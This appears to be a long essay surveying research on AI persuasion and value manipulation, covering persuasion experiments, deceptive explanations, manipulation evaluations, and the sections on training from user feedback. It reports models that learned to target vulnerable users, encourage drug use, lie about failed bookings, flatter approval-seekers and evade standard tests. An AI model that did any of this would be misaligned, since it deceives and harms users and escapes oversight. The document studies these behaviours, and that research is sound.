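Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 explanations of a change. Of these, 990 are sound, and the best of them would persuade 80% of listeners. The other ten flatter or confuse people, and each would persuade 95%. If the AI picked a draft at random, it would use a manipulative one 1% of the time, but if it picked the most persuasive draft, it would always use a manipulative one. Picking at random from the 100 most persuasive drafts would reduce the risk to 10%.

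A better aim is legitimate endorsement, meaning the endorsement people would give if they reasoned well. An AI with this aim would ignore the person's approval in December if that approval would come from manipulation. But nobody has a complete account of what makes reasoning legitimate, and people's ideas about it conflict.

### Facts as the main means of persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried a small version of this search in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults rate their agreement with political statements before and after talking to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

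In one part of the study, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn. A second model, trained to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion, scored the drafts, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest score. With openly available models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The drop in accuracy is small, but in the direction the argument about endorsement predicts.

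The table compares the methods that the researchers tested.

| Method | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Further training after a model's initial training | Up to 51% |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 27% over a basic instruction to persuade (from 8.3 to 10.6 points) |
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 points |
| Personalising the conversation | 0.4 points on average, and never more than 1 |

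The models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make up information made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

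The most persuasive strategy in the study was also the one that looks most like explaining, which complicates the explanation limit. Some strategies that a listener might find easier to recognise, such as recasting an issue in moral terms, worked less well than simply telling the model to persuade.

Other studies disagree about some of these methods. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither personalised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting, and adds that most research has covered public policy, with participants from the United States and Britain.

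In a study by Lin and colleagues (2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election (Vargiu and Nai 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, and the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris (Science in Poland). Among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles (Scientific American), the average shift was ten points (Smithsonian Magazine). Supplying facts was again one of the strongest predictors of persuasion.

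According to Nature Asia, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this may have weakened the effect but did not prevent it, so telling a person about the process in advance does not make them immune to it.

### AI against expert persuaders

People have always had to deal with persuasive speakers, so AI adds to the problem mainly if it is more persuasive than they are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). Their strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people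 who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The debaters' results did not improve significantly after two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. But the AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

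An AI that has to explain a value change could keep to the same slow pace. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the AI would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

AI also had more influence on what people did with their money. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

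### Deceptive explanations

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 Americans to rate how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements seemed, from 1 to 5. An AI then told them whether each statement was true, and they could revise their rating. About half of its verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason for it.

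A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also changed headline ratings 0.29 to 0.40 points more than honest explanations did. Part of this difference may be because honest explanations often told people what they already believed, which left less room for change. The study also has weaknesses. The researchers used GPT-3, which is now very old, and kept only its better explanations. In one trivia example, they count it as true that an aircraft's black box is black, when it is bright orange.

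In the study, people who did well on a test of resisting their first, intuitive answer were no better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation. Illogical explanations for false headlines were less convincing, so checking the logic offers some defence. But a deceptive AI can also argue validly from false or selective premises.

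Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested newer models in full conversations. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either for it or against it. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 people, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. Participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and as containing more new information than the arguments against them.

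### Opinions, beliefs and values

Hardly any of this research measured values, as opposed to opinions or factual beliefs. The table shows what each group of researchers measured and how long the effects lasted.

| Study | What participants rated | Shift straight afterwards | Shift later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement with political positions | 8.3 to 10.6 points with basic or fact-based instructions | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
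| Lin and colleagues | Support for election candidates | 2.3 to 3.9 points in the US | About a third remained after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Agreement with policy positions | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Danry and colleagues | Truth of headlines and trivia | Up to 1.7 points out of 5 from a deceptive verdict alone | Not measured |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 12.1 to 13.6 points | Not measured without a correction |
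| Teng and colleagues | Immorality of particular acts | 0.4 to 1.3 points on a nine-point scale | 0.5 to 1.5 points after two weeks |

The experiment by Teng and colleagues comes closest to measuring values, but it is the smallest. Its participants were 23 years old on average, and the analysis of stricter judgements covered only 26 of them. If the chatbot had made people care more about fairness, for example, they might also have wanted harsher punishment for unfair acts. The results on punishment were inconsistent. The overall effect had disappeared after two weeks, although people whom the chatbot had pushed towards stricter judgements did want more punishment by then. These results don't establish a change in deeper values, but they don't show that the moral shift was superficial either, because the researchers had not instructed the chatbot to change views on punishment.

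These studies are therefore weak evidence that AI can give people new values, but good evidence for the circularity objection. An AI could get permission for a change without first altering the person's values, because a shift in opinion that lasts an afternoon would be enough to suppress an objection until the person has given their verdict.

### Why feeling that one understands is weak evidence

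A user who says "I see" may be sincere and still not understand. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write down how the devices worked, step by step. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It is a good reason to have people restate and apply an explanation, as the measure of difficulty in minutes requires, instead of asking whether it was clear.

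The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that people treat a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought enough. They need such a signal because nobody can investigate everything. But anyone who can create this feeling without giving people understanding can get them to stop asking questions. A conspiracy theory may do this by seeming to explain everything at once. An AI that learns from users' approval could learn to do the same without anyone intending it.

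The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support this concern. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

A user who can give good reasons for a new view may not have reached it through those reasons. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had people rate moral statements on a paper survey, then used a magic trick to reverse some of the statements. When they asked participants to discuss their answers, 69% missed at least one of two reversals. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

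An assistant could exploit the same weakness by misreporting a user's earlier position. The forest's defender should therefore write down in January what the forest means to them, in their own words, and keep the record where the assistant can't edit it. Choice blindness also casts some doubt on the record, since people who defend a reversed answer this easily may not have held the original one very firmly.

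### An explainer with no stake

One safeguard is to have someone other than the company's assistant explain the change, such as a public body's AI or a person with nothing to gain. This would protect against an assistant that favours the building project because the developer is an advertiser.

Using an independent explainer would not deal with a slant that nobody intended. Lin and colleagues instructed their chatbots to stick to facts, but those supporting right-leaning candidates still made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. An explainer built on the same underlying model as the assistant it replaces might have the same slant.

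An explainer that seems neutral can also make people less careful. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus among academic economists, and it persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. Their suspicion was unhelpful in the experiment, where ChatGPT was correcting misconceptions, but suspicion protects people when an AI is wrong. People lose that protection when an explainer seems to have no stake, so it has to actually be independent, and someone still has to check what it tells them.

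### Opposing explainers

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, hoping that each would expose the other's errors. Researchers usually compare such debates with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). But when the adviser was wrong and contradicted someone who had started with the right answer, the person kept that answer only 49% of the time. Debate helped most among people who held mainstream views about COVID-19, who abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with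 a single adviser. Among sceptics, the advantage of debate was smaller and not statistically significant.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on little-known developments in science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve with a single adviser. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would give 50%, and people who start below that level would improve on average by guessing again. Accuracy rose more, from 43.1% to 62.5%, when several people's votes were combined after they had read the debate. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

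Both experiments used questions with a correct answer. Debate could help in the same way with the factual part of explaining a value change. In January, for example, two explainers could dispute whether the assistant's answers would weaken the person's attachment to the forest, and what their life would be like afterwards. But nobody can score a judge's accuracy on whether the forest matters more than the jobs. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) covers subjective questions, but with AI judges instead of human ones. Its main finding, that an AI argues more persuasively for a position it already favours, also suggests that the two sides may be unevenly matched.

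A debate would miss any consideration that both sides leave out. And as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

### Fact-checking

Fact-checking works well against invented evidence. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its arguments for a conspiracy theory then raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in an earlier experiment with the same model. Its arguments against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points. Correcting the false claims afterwards also worked. In the first experiment, people who received corrections ended up believing the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start.

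Some of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory, despite being instructed to. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. It could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context, a practice psychologists call paltering.

The assistant in the forest case does this, though not on purpose, so a fact-checker who examined its answers one at a time would find nothing wrong. The checker would have to review the whole year's answers for omissions, which requires a view about how much attention wildlife deserved. Users can't be expected to do this review themselves, especially when an AI makes 37 claims in 15 minutes.

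### Waiting before the verdict

A delay between the explanation and the verdict would let some of the persuasion wear off. The studies by Lin and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues found that a third or more of the effect on political opinions remained after a month. The 2026 follow-up found that about 15% of the original effect remained after five to ten months. A month's wait would therefore remove most of this kind of influence, but a night's sleep would probably not be enough.

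The moral judgements Teng and colleagues studied had not moved back at all after two weeks. If changes in moral views fade more slowly than changes in political opinions, the wait would need to be longer for exactly the changes the limit is meant to cover. The experiment is too small to show whether they do.

People also forget good reasons. After a month, the forest's defender may have forgotten why the assistant expected their values to change, so someone would have to check their understanding again before asking for a verdict. That check should be short, or it will repeat the persuasion.

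The delay also fails if the person keeps discussing rents and jobs with the same assistant while they wait. These studies all measured what remained after one or a few conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues consider it an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. During the wait, the assistant should discuss the subject only if the person brings it up.

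### Trying to sell the opposite change

The most direct test of a method of explanation is whether it wins approval for the opposite change just as easily. A developer could take two groups of people similar to the forest's defender. One group would hear how they might come to care less about wild places and more about livelihoods, and the other would hear how they might come to change in the opposite direction. The same AI would give both explanations, with the same instructions and at the same length. If 60% of the first group and 58% of the second had no objection, the developer would learn more about the AI's skill than about either change. If the figures were 60% and 15%, the developer would learn something about the changes themselves.

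The unrestricted AI in the conspiracy experiments fails this test because it moved people almost equally in both directions. The version instructed to be accurate does better, moving people 11.0 points in one direction and 4.6 in the other. Teng and colleagues' chatbot also moved moral judgements both ways. Unlike fact-checking, this test can expose a method that persuades people with true statements.

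A method can fail the test even when nothing is wrong with it. Taylor, who could happily become either a cook or a teacher, might accept a good explanation of either future. A method can also pass only because the person is prejudiced. A man who already dislikes immigrants may accept an explanation of how he could become more hostile and reject one of how he could become friendlier.

The AI's own rules can also distort the result. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to argue for conspiracy theories, it usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer who looked only at the totals might conclude that people had resisted bad arguments, when they had hardly heard any. The test is informative only if the AI tries to explain both changes, so someone has to read the conversations. The test also exposes some people to an explanation designed to win them over to a change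 that nobody wants for them. Costello and colleagues told their participants afterwards when the AI had misled them and corrected its false claims, and a developer would have to do the same.

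## Testing AI models for manipulation

Nobody can explain the forest assistant's influence in advance, because neither the user nor the company has noticed it. Developers therefore need tests that can detect such influence, and they have to decide what counts as manipulation before they can build one.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, supplied the definition on which Google DeepMind now bases its tests. An AI's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

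1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change the user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to subvert or degrade the user's decision-making.

Rational persuasion also changes people, but it works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Many conversations mix it with manipulation. For example, a fitness coach might cite good research on exercise and also shame a client about their body. Because the definition of manipulation includes preferences, it can apply to changes in values. It also covers unintended manipulation, since it depends on the likely effect of the output.

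El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is damage to someone's ability to decide for themselves, and manipulation causes it even when the result is good. An AI that used invented statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting would cause process harm while improving the smoker's health. Outcome harm is harm that results from what someone is persuaded to do, and honest persuasion can cause it too. Someone might hear good arguments for a healthier diet, adopt it and develop an eating disorder.

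The explanation limit concerns both the process and the outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues come close to it in a note about rational persuasion. They write that sound arguments do not count as rational persuasion, and veer into manipulation, when they use a language or technical vocabulary the listener cannot follow. An assistant that used correct population genetics to win over someone who could not follow it would therefore be manipulating them. The note covers only arguments, but many value changes happen without one.

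The same paper lists features that help an AI persuade, including flattery, a human-like manner, threats and cherry-picking. Cherry-picking arguably describes the slant in the forest assistant's answers.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants placed their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then gave their view again. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of them to each of these conditions:

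- **Cards.** Participants read a set of static cards that favoured one side.
- **Covert goal.** Participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to win them over to one side. The instructions told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- **Covert goal and manipulative cues.** The model also had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.

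The experiments covered three subjects. In each, the researchers also checked whether people would act on their new view, first by committing in principle and then by giving up or risking money.

| Subject | What participants considered | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Signing a petition | Donating part of their bonus to a campaign group |
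| Finance | How to divide an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one | Asking to talk to a financial adviser | Investing a bonus in their chosen strategy |
| Health | Which of two food supplements to prefer | Asking to talk to a health adviser | Giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers told everyone afterwards.

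The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone crossed the middle of the scale to the side the cards or chatbot favoured. If someone was already on that side, the belief counted as strengthened when they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 40 to 20.

### How often the model used manipulative cues

To measure process harm, the researchers looked for eight cues in the chatbot's replies. In the forest case, the cues might look like this:

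- **guilt:** telling the person that their opposition is keeping their cousin out of work
- **fear:** exaggerating the chance that the town will die without the project
- **othering and maligning:** describing the project's opponents as rich outsiders who despise working people
- **doubt about the person's surroundings:** suggesting that they cannot trust the local paper on wildlife
- **doubt about the person's own perception:** insisting that they remember the forest as richer than it was
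- **false promises:** guaranteeing the cousin a job
- **social pressure:** saying that everyone sensible has come round to the project
- **false urgency:** claiming that they have to decide tonight

A language model searched the public policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt were the most common.

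The 8.8% rate shows that a model may manipulate people simply because it has a side to promote. Most assistants aren't told to promote one, so their rate is probably lower. The closest evidence comes from extra conversations in which another AI played the participant. The rate was 64.5% when the chatbot was told to use the cues, 22.3% when it had a covert goal, and 1.9% when its task was to help the participant decide.

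These percentages are rough because people disagree about what manipulation looks like. The model that searched for cues was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched ordinary people's judgements only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult cases. On a small sample of those cases, agreement between experts and the model was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with the ordinary people slightly less than chance would predict.

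### Whether the conversations changed people

The researchers compared each chatbot with the cards using odds ratios, where a ratio above 1 means the chatbot had more effect than the cards. Among people who started on the other side of a policy question, 174 switched after reading the cards and 379 did not, so the odds of switching were 174/379, or 0.46. After talking to the chatbot with only a covert goal, 232 switched and 276 did not, so the odds were 0.84. The odds ratio is 0.84 divided by 0.46, or about 1.83.

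| Outcome | Chatbot's instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Covert goal and cues | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Covert goal only | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Belief flipped | Covert goal and cues | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| | Covert goal only | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | Covert goal and cues | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Covert goal only | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
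| Commitment of money | Covert goal and cues | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| | Covert goal only | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

An asterisk marks a ratio whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

The chatbot was most effective on finance, where 62% of people who initially held the opposing view switched after talking to the version with only a covert goal, compared with 35% after reading the cards. It generally changed people's beliefs more than their behavior.

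On health, however, that version strengthened the beliefs of 50% of the people who already leaned towards its side, while the cards strengthened those of 58%. The health cards took the form of reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

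Using more cues did not reliably make the chatbot more successful. On public policy, the version instructed to manipulate used cues in more than three times as many replies as the other version, but the two did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. People were less likely to change their beliefs if the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it cast doubt on their sources of information or maligned others. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

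Training a model to avoid all eight cues would therefore spare users some bad treatment, but might leave the model about as influential as before. This fits the earlier finding that political chatbots persuade mainly by supplying facts. The forest assistant would pass a test for the eight cues without any training, because its cherry-picking is not one of them. The belief and behaviour measures would not identify manipulation either, because they also count people who changed their minds for good reasons.

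A good result on one subject or in one country is also weak evidence about other subjects or countries. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six leading models by how often they manipulated in six settings, from negotiations to work the models did as agents. Across 13,590 scenarios, the average correlation between the rankings in different settings was 0.055, which is close to zero. A model that rarely manipulates in a negotiation may still manipulate someone it advises on a moral question.

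### What happens in real conversations

None of these experiments can show how often AI distorts the judgement of people who use it in their own lives. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in their 1.5 million Claude conversations. They call the three problems in their forest example reality distortion, value judgement distortion and action distortion. For each relevant conversation, they rated the potential for each problem as none, mild, moderate or severe.

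Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe rating, given to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The risk is therefore highest in the conversations most likely to involve people's values.

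In the conversations that put value judgements at risk, the AI often judged someone's character, for instance by calling a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them. An AI can give them without using guilt, fear or any of the other cues, so an assistant could pass a test for manipulation and still make many of its users' moral judgements for them.

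The ratings are approximate. The model that produced them came within one level of a human rating more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and that their actions had been in 0.018%. Some users in the second group had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted, and regretted it. A typical reaction, paraphrased to protect users' privacy, was "it wasn't me".

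These users could tell that something had gone wrong by comparing the message with how they would normally write, but the forest's defender has no such evidence in December.

To study trends, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Conversations on high-risk subjects became more common, but the share also rose within those subjects, so the change of subjects cannot fully explain the rise. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but its cause is unknown because it was gradual and the kinds of people who rate conversations may also have changed.

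Users gave riskier conversations higher approval, but this seems to have depended on whether they had noticed a problem. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs received more approval than average. Those with signs of distorted value judgements or actions received much less, probably because the signs often included expressions of regret. Ratings may therefore help to identify harms that users recognise, but users can also give high ratings to conversations that harmed them without their noticing.

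### Models that learn to manipulate from user feedback

Companies use people's ratings to train their models, often through a preference model, which learns to predict the answers people like. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement. Choosing the answer it scored highest, from as many as 32, did not much change how often the chosen answer took over the user's judgement.

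Training directly on users' reactions carries more risk. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on the approval of simulated users. The model learned to encourage drug use when users wanted encouragement, and to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded.

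In one version, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to harmful encouragement, and their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Anyone who tested it with a typical user would have seen good advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

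The researchers tried to fix the problem, with mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up to 75% of the training data. The researchers also used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

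The researchers also let a trained model reason privately before it answered, and it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. When they asked about the advice afterwards, the model defended it as harmless. If the forest assistant had learned its slant from user approval, it might likewise sincerely describe its answers as balanced. Someone with access to its training and conversations would therefore have to check its explanation of how the user's values had changed.

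Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated this kind of training with 11 models of different sizes, making half of the simulated users easy to exploit. Larger models exploited these vulnerable users less when acting as a life coach (a correlation of −0.84 with size), but more when giving advice about risky behaviour as a general assistant (0.81) or answering political questions (0.72). Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would become exploitative. A company therefore cannot assume that a larger model will be safer, or rely on the tests it ran before training.

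In these experiments, the model could tell from a user's profile or way of writing who was likely to reward bad advice, but real users often give no clear sign. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a model on simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers who was at fault. Of the posters the forum had blamed, the model told about 34% before training that they were not at fault. This figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of approval-seekers in training.

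Asking the model for honesty hardly reduced its flattery. In training runs where at least about a quarter of the simulated users sought approval, the model excused 13 percentage points more of the blameworthy posters than before training, and 11 points more when they had asked it to say directly if they were wrong. It still distinguished blameworthy from blameless posters as well as before, but it had become more willing to excuse both groups. When the researchers told the model during training which users wanted approval, it mostly limited its flattery to those users.

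This spread from some users to others is a problem for any rule based on one person's preferences. The forest's defender might ask for frank answers and still get flattery that the assistant learned from strangers. Their explanation in January would have to include how other users' ratings had shaped the assistant, which they could never find out from their own conversations.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues from a mathematical analysis that the root cause of sycophancy is people's preferences, not a failure to model them. If so, modeling those preferences more accurately would not remove the sycophancy.

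The training experiments all used simulated users and models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the rates of manipulation they found do not apply to commercial assistants. But the experiments do show that manipulation can develop without anyone asking for it, and that standard tests can miss it.

### What company rules and the law require

Written rules could fill some of the gaps left by testing. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in its training, tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. This comes close to a duty of disclosure, but Claude has to apply the test to itself. The assistant in the forest case would feel no such discomfort, because it is unaware of its slant.

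In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and faithfulness to what people intend. Versions from 2025 prohibited the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, and counted selective emphasis as steering. That wording would cover a deliberate version of the forest case better than the eight cues do, but an assistant that learned its slant by accident does not obviously have an agenda. Faithfulness to what people intend also leaves open whether the assistant should serve the values the person held in January or those they held in December.

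Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that the ban applies only if the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

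| | Must the AI disclose its influence? | Must the earlier self be able to understand the change? | Does the rule apply without serious harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Not in every case, but reluctance to disclose is a warning sign | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Transparency is a general value | No | Yes |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | No | No | No |

The AI Act's high threshold makes sense because advertisers and shops exploit biases all the time, and a law that banned every AI system that did the same would be very hard to enforce. But a year of accurate answers that leaves someone content with losing a forest would almost certainly fall below that threshold. The companies' rules cover more, although each company can rewrite its own and is largely responsible for checking whether its models follow them.

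None of the three requires what the explanation limit would require. Researchers would need a different kind of study to find out whether an existing assistant would meet that limit.

### A study of what the earlier self would say

The DeepMind experiments covered one conversation per person, and Sharma and colleagues could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. They call for interviews with users, analysis across many conversations and randomised trials, which researchers could combine in a two-stage study.

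The first stage would measure how using an assistant for a year affects people's values. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to use either an ordinary commercial assistant or a search engine for questions about politics, money and relationships, without adding a slant of their own. They would measure everyone's values on several days at both the start and end of the year, because people's answers vary from day to day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 390 people in each group, or 560 if they expected 30% to drop out.

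If the groups' values diverged, researchers with access to the conversations would try to work out why. They might find that the assistant said more about livelihoods than about wildlife, and that its users came to care less about wild places.

In the second stage, the researchers would recruit new volunteers who had not yet used the assistant and who resembled the first group as it was in January. Using this finding, someone independent of the company would explain to half of them how the assistant was likely to change their values, by what means, and how this might affect their lives. The researchers would time how long each person took to be able to restate the explanation and apply it to a new case. A month later, they would briefly check that these volunteers still understood it, then ask whether they objected to the change. The other half would hear an equally long explanation of something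 unrelated. The researchers could then compare the two halves' values to see whether the explanation itself had changed them.

Suppose 80% of the volunteers understood within ten minutes and 55% of those objected. Suppose also the first group's conversations contained no manipulative cues and its members rated the assistant highly. The assistant would then have passed the existing tests while changing people in a way most of them would have refused. If only 5% objected, the tests would be missing much less than the forest case suggests.

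Volunteers who objected would have to be free to avoid the assistant, so the researchers could not follow them to see whether their values changed anyway. The researchers would therefore learn what people like the earlier self think of a change, not what a particular user would have thought. The company would also need to keep the same model running for both stages. Companies now replace their models every few months, so an explanation based on last year's assistant might describe an influence that the current one no longer has.

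## Handling changes that cannot be explained in advance

A study like this works only for changes that someone can describe to the volunteers. L. A. Paul argues that for some changes, including several of the biggest in an ordinary life, no advance description is good enough. If Paul is right, even an honest AI that knew everything about such a change could not fully explain it in advance.

### Paul's argument

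*Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) begins with Dracula offering someone a single chance to become a vampire. The person has talked to vampires, who love their new lives. A friend who has already accepted says that drinking blood seemed disgusting to him too before he became a vampire, and that only a vampire can understand what is good about being one. The person knows as much about vampires as a human can, but not what it is like to be one. They also have reason to distrust the vampires' reports, because Dracula's bite may have twisted what the vampires want.

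Paul distinguishes between the epistemic and personal effects of a transformative experience. The epistemic effect is what a person learns from it, and the personal effect is the change in their core preferences or sense of who they are. Tasting Vegemite for the first time has only an epistemic effect, so the explanation limit would not apply to it.

Paul illustrates the epistemic effect with Mary, a character borrowed from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has lived since birth in a black-and-white room and has learned all the science of colour, but still learns something when she first sees red. Paul adds that Mary cannot tell beforehand whether red will delight or frighten her.

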